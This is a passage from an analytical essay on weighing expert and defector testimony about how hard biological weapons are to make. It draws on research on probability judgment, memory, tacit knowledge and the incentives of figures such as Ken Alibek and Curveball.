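Some of the Russian's change of mind could therefore have come from answering the same question twice. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people who hear a question again may assume something was wrong with their first answer. Another part could have been a general loss of confidence, which might also have happened if she had asked him to explain something unrelated, such as a refrigerator. The drop among people who only typed was small, though, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The Russian's shift from "obviously" to "not so simple" sounds larger, although nobody measured it.

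### When a list changes a probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such shifts differently in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. People usually judge an event more probable when its description lists specific possibilities, which psychologists call unpacking. For example, "death by accident" seems less likely than "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", although both phrases cover the same deaths.

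Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect in doctors judging the sort of case they see at work. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half did the same for a longer list, which had those two diagnoses, three more, and "none of the above". On the short list, "none of the above" covered the same illnesses as the last four entries on the long one, so it should have had the same probability as those four combined. The doctors gave it 50%, but gave the four entries a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

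In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in the hospital, leave it but die within a year, live for one to ten years, or live longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the average estimates for the four outcomes should have added up to 100%. They were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%.

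The Russian was judging whether a group would succeed or fail. Going through the job stage by stage splits failure into separate possibilities, such as failing to obtain the organism, scale up or weaponize. *Support Theory* predicts that listing these separately makes success seem less likely, whether or not the new judgment is closer to the truth. It also implies that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could have made success seem more likely to him by asking for all the ways a group might succeed, such as recruiting a specialist, getting help from a government or settling for a cruder result. She doesn't mention trying this.

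She could have shifted the answers just by asking for a list of stages, even if she hinted at nothing. Redelmeier and colleagues considered whether their doctors had taken the mention of an outcome as a sign that it was likely. To check, they asked 149 medical students about the heart attack patient. Half estimated the chance that he would survive his hospital stay, and half estimated the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If the students had inflated whatever they were asked about, the total would have been well over 100%. In nonmedical experiments, the effect also appeared when people knew that the researchers had picked the outcome at random.

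Unpacking can make a judgment better or worse, and Redelmeier and colleagues separate two ways in which it works. The longer list of diagnoses could remind doctors of illnesses they had overlooked. Naming a survival period only drew attention to it, since everybody already knows that a patient may live for six years, and every group's estimate came out above the frequency in the medical literature. The researchers still advise doctors to unpack broad categories to reduce overconfidence.

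Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says she supplied the headings and the Russian filled in the requirements himself. That looks more like reminding than highlighting, and he had presumably dealt with those requirements in his own career. His list is therefore better evidence than the conclusion he drew from it. "They would need a team" comes from experience, but "so it isn't simple" also depends on how he weighed the list, which the form of the conversation probably affected.

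The same test applies to veterans who raise the alarm. At a legislative hearing or on television, a weapons scientist is usually asked only whether a terrorist could do this, not to go through the stages. If the question also describes one vivid attack, the Tel Aviv result suggests that the attack will seem more probable than it should. Unpacking can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether to order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% wanted the scan, and when it also listed four other conditions, 32% did. A briefing that lists many kinds of attack may affect officials in the same way. So veterans who warn and veterans who reassure may disagree partly because they are asked different questions at hearings than in scholarly interviews.

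### Eight stages and three tries

A witness could judge every stage correctly and still be badly wrong about the whole job, because people find it hard to combine probabilities in their heads. Suppose a job has eight stages and a group has an 80% chance of getting through each one, whatever happened at the others. Its chance of getting through all eight is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. The Russian could have been sincere both times, since each stage looks easy even though the whole job looks hard.

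This result depends on how finely the interviewer divides the work. If she splits each stage in two and the witness again says 80% each time, his sixteen answers imply an overall chance of about 3%. To be consistent with his original answers, he would have to raise his estimate to about 89% for each half-stage, and the experiments on unpacking give little reason to expect that he would.

The 17% also depends on a group getting only one try at each stage. With three independent tries, all three fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the group gets through each stage 99.2% of the time and through all eight about 94% of the time. The host of Hear This Idea asked whether someone could simply run a thousand batches and hope that one worked. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a failure can waste weeks or months of work, which limits how many tries a group can make. She also said that scientists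 often repeat what they believe is the same procedure, fail again and again, and then succeed without knowing why. That suggests a group can sometimes get through a stage by trying repeatedly, even if nobody has understood the problem.

The weak point of the 94% figure is its assumption that tries and stages are independent. In the New York virus laboratory that Vogel studied, the staff found that one biological ingredient varied with the season and the supplier, so they decided to buy it always from the same supplier and at the right time of year. A group that didn't know this could fail three times in a row by using the same poor ingredient in each batch. If every failure has a cause that persists from one try to the next, extra tries don't help. A cause shared by all the stages, however, can raise the chance of completing the whole job. If four groups in five are well run and pass every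 stage, while the fifth passes none, the success rate is 80% both for each stage and for the whole job.

| Assumption about the eight stages | Chance of getting through all of them |
|---|---|
| One try at each, all independent | 17% |
| Three independent tries at each | 94% |
| Three tries, but every failure has a cause that persists | 17% |
| Three tries, and half of first-try failures have a cause that persists | 43% |
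| One try, and the same groups succeed or fail at every stage | 80% |

The 80% success rate per stage is only an illustration, not an estimate of the real odds. But the table does show what veterans could usefully testify about. A former production manager can't know the probability that a terrorist group would succeed, but he may well remember whether a second attempt at a failed batch usually failed too, and whether anyone ever found out why.

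### Memory after ten years and after forty

The American veterans were recalling work that had ended about four decades earlier, and the Soviet veterans work that had ended one to two decades earlier. Over such periods, some kinds of memory last much better than others. Memories of routines are the most reliable, followed in order by dates, durations, causes, and beliefs about what would have happened otherwise. No experiment compares all five, but each successive kind requires a witness to add more to what he saw.

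A routine is something the witness did or watched hundreds of times, such as who worked with whom and who had to sign what. In *Archives of Memory* (1990), Alice Hoffman, an oral historian, and Howard Hoffman, an experimental psychologist, tested Howard's memories of serving in a mortar company in the Second World War over a comparable period. He gave his account from memory more than thirty years after the events, and again a few years later. They compared both accounts with the company's records, photographs and other people's recollections. The two accounts agreed closely and the records supported much of what he said, but he had completely forgotten some events and could not recall them even when he saw the documents. The Hoffmans proposed that people have an "archival" memory of episodes they have gone over many times, which hardly changes afterwards.

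The Hoffmans' findings give some reason to trust a veteran who describes how his laboratory ran or what happened on the day of an accident. But they studied only one man, and memories of how hard a task felt can't be checked against a log, as memories of where a military company was can. Repetition can also make a mistake stick in memory as firmly as a fact. A scientist who has told the same story to a debriefer, a journalist and a scholar may be consistent mainly because he has told it so often.

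People remember dates less well than other details of an event. In *My Memory* (1986), the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar describes recording events in his own life over six years, noting what happened, who was there, where and when. He later tested himself by looking at one of these details and trying to recall the rest. Knowing what had happened helped him most, and the date alone was almost useless. A weapons scientist who places an event in 1974 may easily be off by a year or two. This does limited harm, because an interviewer can often work out the date by asking which building the scientist was in or who was director.

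To report how long something took, people have to remember two dates and decide what counts as the beginning and the end. They also round. Janellen Huttenlocher, Larry Hedges and Norman Bradburn found in *Reports of Elapsed Time* (1990) that people asked how long ago something happened favored convenient values such as 14, 30 or 60 days. The argument about tacit knowledge relies heavily on two figures, five years and two decades, and both are convenient values. Five years is especially convenient in the Soviet case, because Soviet ministries planned in five-year periods. With rounding alone, five years could mean anything from about four to six, and two decades anything from fifteen years to twenty-five, but the learning would still have been slow. Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argue in *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events* (2005) that people tend to remember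 tasks as shorter than they were, which would make the veterans' figures too low. But the research they reviewed concerns much shorter tasks than founding an institute.

The wording of a question can also change a remembered quantity. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who were asked about cars that "smashed" answered about 40 miles an hour on average, and those who heard "contacted" answered about 32. A former bioweapons scientist may likewise give different numbers when asked "How long did it take you to master the work?" and "How soon could you do the work?", both because the wording influences his estimate and because mastering something is a higher standard than doing it.

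When a witness explains why something happened, he goes beyond what he saw. He may have seen a batch fail and inferred that the new technician lacked the touch, or he may have adopted that explanation from a colleague. If five colleagues give the same explanation thirty years later, they may be repeating one person's guess. Knowing how things turned out also changes how people remember their own earlier judgments. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their estimates. Students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened. A veteran who knows that a project failed may similarly remember having doubted it from the start.

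A claim that an institute would have taken ten years without outside trainers, or that a terrorist group would fail, is a judgment rather than a memory, even when an eyewitness makes it, and hindsight affects it directly. Paying people to resist hindsight helps only partly. Conversable Economist's *The curse of knowledge* (2021) describes an experiment in which students who knew an outcome from 1980 earned money for estimating what other students, who did not know it, had predicted. Market incentives cut the error by about half. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley dates the Russian's "easy" to just after someone had used anthrax to kill people in the United States. The Americans she interviewed from 2008 onward had seen several years pass without another such attack. Recent news could have pushed the Russian toward alarm and the Americans toward reassurance without their noticing.

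### How can anyone testify to tacit knowledge?

Biologists sometimes say their cells look happy, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that they can't explain what a happy cell is. Interviewing people therefore seems an odd way to look for tacit knowledge.

A witness can still notice that something was missing without knowing what it was. For example, a veteran can report that a test stopped working when a particular technician left, even if they never knew what the technician did to make it work. A manager or a secretary could have noticed that too, so an interviewer can compare several people's accounts.

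*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a review of training methods, reports that medical experts who describe a procedure to beginners typically omit about 70% of the decisions it requires. The review attributes this to long practice, which makes the decisions largely unconscious. A retired weapons scientist listing stages for a visiting scholar probably leaves out at least as much, since he has less reason to be thorough than a surgeon whose pupils will treat patients. His "not so simple" may therefore still understate the difficulty.

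The same research also suggests that experts can put some of what they omit into words. Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for drawing out what experts know, mostly through structured questions. In one assessment that the review cites, surgical experts described an average of 22% more steps when prompted this way than when they taught without it. Steps and decisions are different measures, so one percentage can't be subtracted from the other. But some of what the surgeons had left out was explicit knowledge that nobody had asked for in the right way, and the same is probably true of what weapons veterans leave out.

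The reasoning can also become circular. A scholar can treat a veteran's description of a trick of the trade as evidence of know-how, but also treat his inability to describe one as evidence that the know-how was tacit. His silence should count only alongside evidence that could have turned out differently, such as a second team failing even though it had the written procedure.

### What a better interview would look like

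Medical researchers have developed methods for interviewing experts who can't fully describe what they do. In *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, the expert carries out a procedure on a mannequin while explaining it as if to a first-year trainee. He then goes over the steps from memory, adding any he left out, and watches the video of the procedure with the interviewer. In the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, interviewers go through an operation step by step, asking at each one for examples of good and bad performance and for errors the surgeon has made or seen. The framework typically uses more than 15 experts and allows three to six months.

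Weapons veterans can't and shouldn't demonstrate their old work, but other techniques would still be available. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists interviews that use probing questions to prompt recall and interviews that review one critical incident in detail. An interviewer could begin by asking a veteran to tell the story of his institute in his own way, before anyone mentions terrorists or difficulty. She could then ask about particular failures: what he saw himself, what others told him, how long the delay lasted, how much of it was spent waiting for supplies or permission, and whether the next attempt failed for the same reason. She should ask just as carefully about newcomers who learned quickly and transfers that went smoothly, because a researcher looking for barriers may not hear about them otherwise. Documents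 should come last, as they did for the Hoffmans, so that his unaided memory is recorded first. None of these questions requires him to describe a method, so it would be safer to share the transcripts with other scholars.

Forecasts should be handled separately. Before any walk-through, each veteran should define success and write down the probability that a specified kind of group would achieve it. Some veterans would then list ways the group could fail, others would list ways it could succeed, and a third set would explain something unrelated. All of them would then give a probability again. If the estimates moved in opposite directions depending on the list, the change of mind that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley saw would be better evidence of the question's effect than of how hard the weapons are to make. If the estimates fell after both lists but not after the unrelated explanation, the case that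 the walk-through corrects overconfidence would be much stronger.

There may never have been enough willing veterans for such a test. Gaviria and Corredor calculate that reliably detecting an effect as large as Rozenblit and Keil's requires about 64 people per group, so three groups would require almost 200 retired weapons scientists. But researchers could run the same test with people who make vaccines, by asking how long a new employee would need to learn their work. Vaccine companies have training records, so the researchers could also check which way of asking gave the more accurate answer.

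## What did defectors and consultants stand to gain?

Even a weapons scientist who remembers accurately and is interviewed carefully may have a reason to slant his answers. Ken Alibek's motives have drawn the most attention because his warnings influenced American policy and he later earned his living from biodefense.

### Alibek's two careers

Alibek, originally Kanatjan Alibekov, grew up in Kazakhstan, qualified as a physician and earned a doctorate in microbiology while rising through the Soviet army. He recalled in NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors* (2001) that he took command of the Stepnogorsk plant in 1983, at 32, with orders to develop a new anthrax weapon. Biopreparat promoted him to a top position in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007), and he was its first deputy director from 1988 to 1992.

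In December 1991 Alibek joined a delegation that toured former American weapons sites. According to Max Perutz's 2000 review of Alibek's memoir in The New York Review of Books, a superior told Alibek to come back with evidence of an American program whatever he saw. Alibek said in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that another general had threatened to fire subordinates who found no evidence. The sites were abandoned, and Alibek reported that he did not believe the Americans had a program. He resigned from the army within weeks. He told The Independent that the KGB then had him followed, and in the autumn of 1992 he fled to the United States with his wife and three children.

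Alibek's report on the American sites is more credible because it went against his own interests. His superiors wanted the opposite answer, and the general who made the threat was later promoted. However, the story of the threat comes from Alibek himself, and it makes him look good.

American intelligence officers debriefed Alibek with the help of William Patrick, the Fort Detrick veteran. Charles Bailey, a retired Army colonel who was studying the Russian program for the Defense Intelligence Agency, saw the debriefings up close and became Alibek's friend. In the mid-1990s an Alabama company with intelligence contracts hired Alibek as a consultant and asked him to write a history of the Soviet program. He and Bailey then moved to Battelle, a large research organization, and later to Hadron, a Virginia firm with ties to the intelligence agencies.

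Alibek began speaking in public in 1998. His statement to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that May, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (Alibek, 1998), identifies him as a program manager at Battelle. Vaughn Forrest, the committee aide who took the lead in arranging the hearing, later became a consultant to Hadron and a fellow director of one of Alibek's companies. Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard*, came out in 1999.

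By his own count, Alibek won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself or for organizations that hired him. Not all of it was personal income, since research contracts also pay for laboratories and staff. Some of the money came through earmarks, in which members of Congress direct an agency to fund a particular project. In March 2004 Representative James Saxton scolded Anthony Tether, the head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, for giving Alibek too little support. Tether had held back because Alibek was testing mixtures of drugs, which made it hard to tell what was working. He told the Los Angeles Times that he continued the funding only after Alibek agreed to run experiments that the agency's staff had designed. He also said that some of the later work in mice showed promise.

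Alibek's advice to Congress sometimes matched what his company was developing. In July 2001 the same agency awarded $3.59 million to Advanced Biosystems. On 12 October he testified under oath as the company's president at a House Committee on Government Reform hearing, published as *Combating Terrorism* (2002). He said that attackers could use "very primitive devices", that vaccines were a poor defense against terrorism, and that the government should spend more on treatments and on drugs for use soon after exposure. He also objected to ranking biological threats by likelihood, saying that the military had shut down an entire defensive research division because an American assessment in the early 1980s had ranked them that way. Columbia University's *The demon in the freezer?* describes his remedy as a program to boost people's general immunity.

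A company that sells protection against many germs at once benefits if nobody can say which germ matters most. But listeners can check some of Alibek's arguments. His case for treatments doesn't depend on his honesty, because vaccines have to be given in advance and nobody can predict which agent a terrorist will choose. His motives matter more when the audience has to take his word for something, such as what a Soviet institute achieved or what an untrained group could do.

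### What Alibek saw, heard and guessed

Alibek is most reliable on the Soviet production of anthrax, because he ran part of it. Philip Russell, a retired Army general and physician who worked on smallpox defenses in the Bush administration, told the Los Angeles Times that he was convinced Alibek had solid first-hand information about it. Western scientists who had inspected Soviet facilities in 1991 told Perutz that Alibek's book *Biohazard* contained many inaccuracies but did not exaggerate the scale of the program. They said Alibek had known only part of the program in detail. His account matched an earlier defector's, according to The Independent. He gave the core of it to debriefers in 1992, years before he had a company to promote.

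Even so, Alibek's figures can mislead. He wrote that one factory could produce two tons of anthrax a day. A British inspector who had seen the plant told Perutz that this could only have been a suspension in water, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson estimated that the dry product would have weighed less than a fortieth as much. Alibek may have been quoting a real plant figure, but a reader who imagines two tons of powder will badly overestimate what the factory could produce.

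Other writers have also repeated Alibek's claims, which can make one witness look like several. For example, Tucker and Vogel (2000) cite him for their list of the agents that the Soviet Union had weaponized. Vogel later ran the oral history with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

Alibek was less reliable about work he had only heard of. He raised the possibility that Russian scientists had put Ebola genes into the smallpox virus. Russell recalled that when pressed on such claims, Alibek turned out to have heard them from somebody else. Russell thought this one was "probably not true". Alibek replied that he had based the comments on articles in Russian scientific journals. Frontline asked Christopher Davis, the British intelligence officer who debriefed Vladimir Pasechnik, what evidence there was for such a virus. Davis said that any weapons program has people working at the edge of what is possible.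 That makes the claim plausible but isn't evidence that anyone made the virus.

Alibek was also relying on hearsay when he said that Soviet specialists had gone to work for Iraq and Iran. He told the House subcommittee there was "some information" about this, but admitted he had no idea how many had gone to the Middle East. Perutz complained that the memoir offered no evidence for a similar claim.

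His claims about Iraqi weapons went further beyond what he knew. In March 2003 he told an online forum there was "no doubt" in his mind that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Four years later, after searchers found no biological weapons, he said that people who had visited Iraqi sites had been certain there was an offensive program, and added that "we need to look for the traces". Russell didn't think anybody could have hidden such a program for so long.

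Many people without Alibek's financial interests made the same mistake. David Franz, an American biodefense veteran who had inspected Iraqi sites, admits in Discover's *Infectious Defense* that he told television viewers searchers would definitely find chemical weapons. Alibek's error therefore does little to show that money influenced him, but it is good evidence that his experience in the Soviet program did not help him judge Iraq.

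In 2003 George Mason University announced findings by Alibek and a colleague suggesting that smallpox vaccination might increase immunity to HIV. One leading medical journal had already declined to publish them, and another rejected a paper on the work after peer review. Alibek said that the announcement had not been his decision alone and attributed the criticism to professional jealousy. The episode raises doubts about his judgment as a researcher, but has little bearing on what he saw at Stepnogorsk.

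Bailey also lost some of his confidence in Alibek because Alibek's account of the Russian program changed. In 1999 Alibek had written that a large part of the Soviet program remained viable, but in November 2005 a Russian news agency quoted him as saying that Russia had stopped all work to develop biological weapons by the early 1990s. He was speaking in Almaty, and he later sought to build a drug factory in Ukraine. When the Los Angeles Times asked Bailey whether the change made him reassess Alibek's earlier statements about global threats, he said that it did. The two statements are partly compatible, because a country can stop developing weapons and keep the ability to resume. *Biohazard* already contained a similar tension. According to Perutz, its introduction says that offensive research has ended, but a later passage cites evidence that some facilities are still in use.

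Alibek's forecasts about terrorists were guesses, because he had spent his career in a state program. They were also more hedged than his reputation suggests. He told Frontline that sophisticated weapons were "quite difficult" to make and that ordinary terrorists could not do it, but that primitive weapons able to kill thousands were not very difficult. When the interviewer described an attack from a recent government exercise, Alibek said he wouldn't expect significant damage. He also doubted that the Russian government would sell its technology or strains. But he thought Aum Shinrikyo would eventually succeed, because a group learns from each failed attempt.

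### Pasechnik, Popov and Patrick

Vladimir Pasechnik took a greater risk than Alibek, since the Soviet Union still existed when he defected in 1989. Asylum gave him a reason to make his information sound important. According to Davis, he described a huge, secret program with strategic aims, meaning it was designed to affect the outcome of a whole war. His account is evidence about the program's scale, but he isn't known for any public claim about how easily a small group could make biological weapons. Unlike Alibek, he never made a career of warning about them.

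Davis, who relayed much of this, also had a stake in it. He recalls that academics doubted his colleagues' suspicions during the 1980s, so Pasechnik's arrival vindicated them. Davis, not Pasechnik, told Frontline that a biological weapon could be "fairly simple and dirty", made in small quantities in a back room, and still be highly effective for terrorism.

Sergei Popov worked at Vector from 1976 to 1986 and then at Obolensk, another Biopreparat institute, until he defected to Britain in 1992. These dates come from a November 2000 interview reposted by the blogger jbmoore61 (2008). By the time of the NOVA interview, Popov was working with Alibek in the United States. Alibek said Popov had told him how easy it was to steal from the Russian facilities. He added that the stolen items were plasmids, small rings of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering, rather than disease agents. This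 is hearsay about lax security in Russia, and it is little evidence of how hard it is to make a weapon.

The two men's agreement is also less informative because they shared an employer. Colleagues exchange stories, and both men benefited if the government took the Soviet legacy seriously. Others also found Popov's testimony useful, including Senator Lieberman (2004), who attached Popov's 2000 interview to a statement supporting incentives for the biodefense industry.

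William Patrick worked as a consultant after his years at Fort Detrick. His living depended on demand for his expertise in biological weapons, and the end of the Cold War could have left that expertise of only historical interest. Patrick remembers laying his head on the table when he heard the Soviet production figures during Alibek's debriefing, which showed that his own knowledge still mattered.

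In the joint NOVA interview, Patrick called his view of the terrorist threat "very similar" to Alibek's but then described a quite different one. He did not think terrorists without significant training and experience could develop an agent that would seriously harm the country. He worried more about a hostile government that might support terrorists, and about former Soviet scientists who could transform Iraq's program with a few changes.

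Alibek was much less reassuring about know-how. He said that a technique might have cost several million dollars ten years earlier, but now anyone could get the information for the price of a translator. Patrick called this scary but did not ask whether the buyer could make the technique work. Alibek's remark is about the price of explicit knowledge. It does not conflict with the veterans' reports that written procedures were not enough, unless buying a technique means being able to use it.

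Patrick's doubt about what untrained terrorists could do is more informative than his alarm about hostile states. It went against the fear that brought him work, and he voiced it beside a friend who had just said he was very worried. But his doubt also made experts like him look indispensable, and a threat from states with skilled scientists would still give a consultant plenty of work.

### Curveball and the cost of relying on one man

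An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball shows how badly an uncorroborated defector can mislead a government. He arrived in Germany in 1999, asked for asylum and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. German intelligence did not let the CIA question him before the war, but passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about a hundred reports of them. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. Searchers found none after the invasion, and in 2005 a presidential commission concluded that Curveball had made up his story. He told *The Guardian* in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

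Curveball needed asylum and wanted his government overthrown, so a person can have strong reasons to invent a threat without any research contract. His story may also have sounded familiar to experts who had read Alibek's *Biohazard*, which, according to Perutz's summary, mentions Soviet plants that moved around to escape inspectors. An analyst could have mistaken that familiarity for corroboration, and could have made the same mistake about the number of reports, since even a hundred reports from one man come from a single witness.

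Officials who receive testimony have interests and habits of their own. Vogel devoted part of a book to the CIA's assessments of Iraqi biological weapons. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Kathleen M. Vogel, "Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?"*, she emphasized how expertise, secrecy and styles of storytelling shape what an intelligence agency believes. A source whose vivid story fits an existing fear may therefore face less scrutiny than one who contradicts it.

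Alibek's account of the Soviet program had much better support than Curveball's claims. Pasechnik had given a similar account three years earlier, Western inspectors had seen several of the sites, and Patrick knew enough about the work to judge Alibek's technical answers. None of those checks covered Alibek's claims about Iraq or terrorists. Nobody has shown that he invented those claims, as Curveball did his, but they had equally little corroboration.

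### What the people who stayed had to lose

Scientists who stayed in Russia and Kazakhstan had no American book contract to protect, but they worried about blame, prosecution and their salaries.

Davis recalls that the scientists who received his inspection team in 1991 feared it would take home information that implicated them personally under international law. When he asked about dents in the steel door of a test chamber, they told him that workmen had hammered the door into place. During an inspection, fear of blame encourages people to deny that a weapons program existed. Twenty years later, when denial has become pointless, the same fear gives them a reason to say that the work was hard and the weapons never really worked, because people are more easily forgiven for a weapon that failed than for one that was ready to use.

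Fear of blame also affects how people explain delays. A former laboratory head has good reason to say that his superiors set impossible deadlines or that another institute sent him poor material. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewees told her about unworkable orders and colleagues who faked results. Such stories embarrass the institution but can excuse the speaker, so they are more credible when the witness admits that he faked a result himself.

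Russia punishes people who reveal information about the Soviet program. *Biohazard* describes an earlier reason for caution: an engineer who tried to retire to his mother's village drowned, and Alibek's superior would not say whether it was murder. A retired scientist who fears prosecution can complain about a bad manager more safely than he can describe a process that worked. If many scientists choose the safer topic, interviewers will hear more about failure than about success, even if everyone tells the truth. American bioweapons scientists, who also did secret work, may feel some of the same pressure.

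Professional pride can make the work sound harder or easier than it was. A scientist who says a task took years of practice implies that he mastered something difficult. But scientists can also show pride by making their work sound routine. Alibek compared his factory's reliability to that of a Coca-Cola plant, and told Patrick he had been disappointed when his production line made only 300 tons in a season. Listeners may take such remarks as proof that the work is easy, although it took a large factory and a state budget to make it routine.

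Western grants meant to keep weapons experts at home mattered a great deal to recipients, since Davis reported that some Biopreparat staff had gone six months without pay. American subsidies helped Koltsovo, the site of Vector, switch to products such as diagnostic kits and enriched milk for children. An applicant could benefit from seeming to have rare and dangerous skills, since there would be little point in paying him to stay if any foreign buyer could do the same work by following a translated article. The grants therefore encouraged scientists to say that know-how resided in people, which is close to the central claim of the barrier argument. They also encouraged officials to warn that foreign governments were eager to hire those people. A scientist who wanted to seem harmless had the opposite incentive, and might play down his part in weapons work.

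### How much does a paid warning tell anyone?

A likelihood ratio measures how much a statement should change a listener's mind. It is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability if it were false. A ratio of 1 means the statement carries no information, like a smoke alarm that sounds whether or not there is a fire.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 25% chance that a small group could easily make a weapon that kills many people, and a 75% chance that it would be hard. Suppose also that a consultant whose company sells biodefense products would say "easy" 98% of the time if it were easy, but also 80% of the time if it were hard, because alarm helps sell those products. He is then only about 1.2 times as likely (98/80) to say "easy" when it is true as when it is false, so his answer should raise the listener's estimate from 25% to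 only about 29%.

Now suppose the consultant says that making biological weapons is hard. Under the same assumptions, he would say this 20% of the time if it were hard and 2% of the time if it were easy. His statement is ten times as likely if it is hard, so the listener's confidence that it is hard should rise from 75% to about 97%. These numbers, like the others in the table, are invented.

| Statement (invented numbers) | Chance he says it if true | Chance he says it if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the statement, before and after |
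|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid consultant says "it is easy" | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 25% → 29% |
| The same consultant says "it is hard" | 20% | 2% | 10 | 75% → 97% |
| Expert with nothing at stake says "it is easy" | 80% | 20% | 4 | 25% → 57% |
| Proud veteran says "it was hard" | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 75% → 80% |

A consultant's warning is weak evidence in this example even if he sincerely believes it. The strength of the evidence depends on whether he would have said something else if the facts were different. Hearing him repeat the warning on five television programs adds almost no evidence, because a man who says it once for business reasons will probably say it again for the same reasons.

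Alibek's contracts are a reason to stop relying on his forecasts, but not to conclude that making biological weapons is hard. If he would be about as likely to say it was easy whether or not that was true, his saying so is little evidence either way. It would be evidence that the work is hard only if he were more likely to say "easy" when that was false than when it was true.

In real cases, a ratio of 10 can easily be too high. Alibek's statement that ordinary terrorists could not make sophisticated weapons seems to go against his interest, but it also showed off the skill of the people who could make them, and he immediately added that primitive weapons were a serious danger. Suppose a consultant would make such an admission 10% of the time when the work was easy, rather than 2%. The ratio then drops from 10 to 2, and the listener's belief that the work is hard rises only to about 86%.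 Patrick's doubt about untrained terrorists should be discounted similarly.

The last row of the table applies the same test to evidence for barriers. If a retired scientist would nearly always say that his life's work was difficult, his saying so is weak evidence that it was. Specific details that he had no reason to invent are more useful, such as that a new colleague learned a task in a week, or that his own mistake caused a delay. He might easily have left these out.

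### Do these motives hurt alarm more than barriers?

The incentives of defectors and consultants cast more doubt on their testimony that biological weapons are easy to make than on their testimony that the work is hard. Alibek's income depended on other people's fear of an attack, and he had little direct knowledge of small groups. No comparable industry paid veterans for saying that the work was hard. According to the foreword to *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005), the federal government appropriated almost $30 billion against bioterrorism within four years, with virtually no threat analysis. Some of that money was bound to reward people who described the threat in frightening terms.

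This conclusion applies much more to forecasts about terrorists than to recollections of the Soviet program. Alibek's description of the program's scale held up against other sources, and he had given it before the contracts arrived. That description is his best evidence, and the $28 million is not a good reason to dismiss it along with his weakest claims.

The case for alarm also never rested on defectors alone. American intelligence officials were already making it in the mid-1980s, before Pasechnik or Alibek had left the Soviet Union. James Woolsey, who directed the CIA from 1993 to 1995, said in PBS's *James Woolsey* that biological terrorism was easy compared with terrorism using other weapons of mass destruction. The CIA had debriefed Alibek, so Woolsey's view may partly derive from his. But officials at the October 2001 hearing also had a more skeptical view available to them. John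 Parachini, a RAND Corporation analyst who sat beside Alibek, told the subcommittee that a devastating biological attack had proved a formidable task even for states.

People who argue that biological weapons are hard to make also have something to gain, although less. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has built much of her reputation on the claim, as Hear This Idea summarizes it, that policymakers underestimate how hard these weapons are to make. Her professional reputation would suffer if she decided that they were easy. Her witnesses also had reasons to say the work was hard, including pride, fear of blame and sometimes the memory of Western grants. These interests are harder to see than a federal contract, and a critic who examines only Alibek's finances will miss them.

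Some veterans may also have a public-spirited reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were. A retired scientist who knows that story might reasonably decide to stress every obstacle in public, just as Alibek could sincerely feel a duty to warn. Either man could do this without lying, by choosing which facts to emphasize.

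Franz had spent his career in biodefense, yet he told Discover that a biological attack was not necessarily as easy as everyone said, and that the classic agents posed significant technical difficulties. But he attributed the absence of even the technically simplest kinds of attack to a lack of intent.

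## Whose testimony is missing?

Nearly everyone who has described the Soviet program from the inside worked for Biopreparat. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that no military officer or official who ran the program has talked about it "except to deny that it existed or to belie its offensive intent". Alibek held an army rank, but he made his career in Biopreparat. Zilinskas (2006) had already warned in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that the testimony covered only the ostensibly civilian part of the program and not the Defense Ministry's share, which he called "larger and more important".

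It is doubtful that the Defense Ministry's side of the Soviet program was larger than Biopreparat. Amy Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), counts roughly 15,000 people under the ministry's 15th Directorate and about 30,000 weapons staff in Biopreparat. An older estimate from the Federation of American Scientists puts about 10,000 in the ministry's laboratories, also a minority. Smithson's sources include Alibek's memoir, so even the headcount for the ministry, whose staff have stayed silent, relies partly on Biopreparat testimony.

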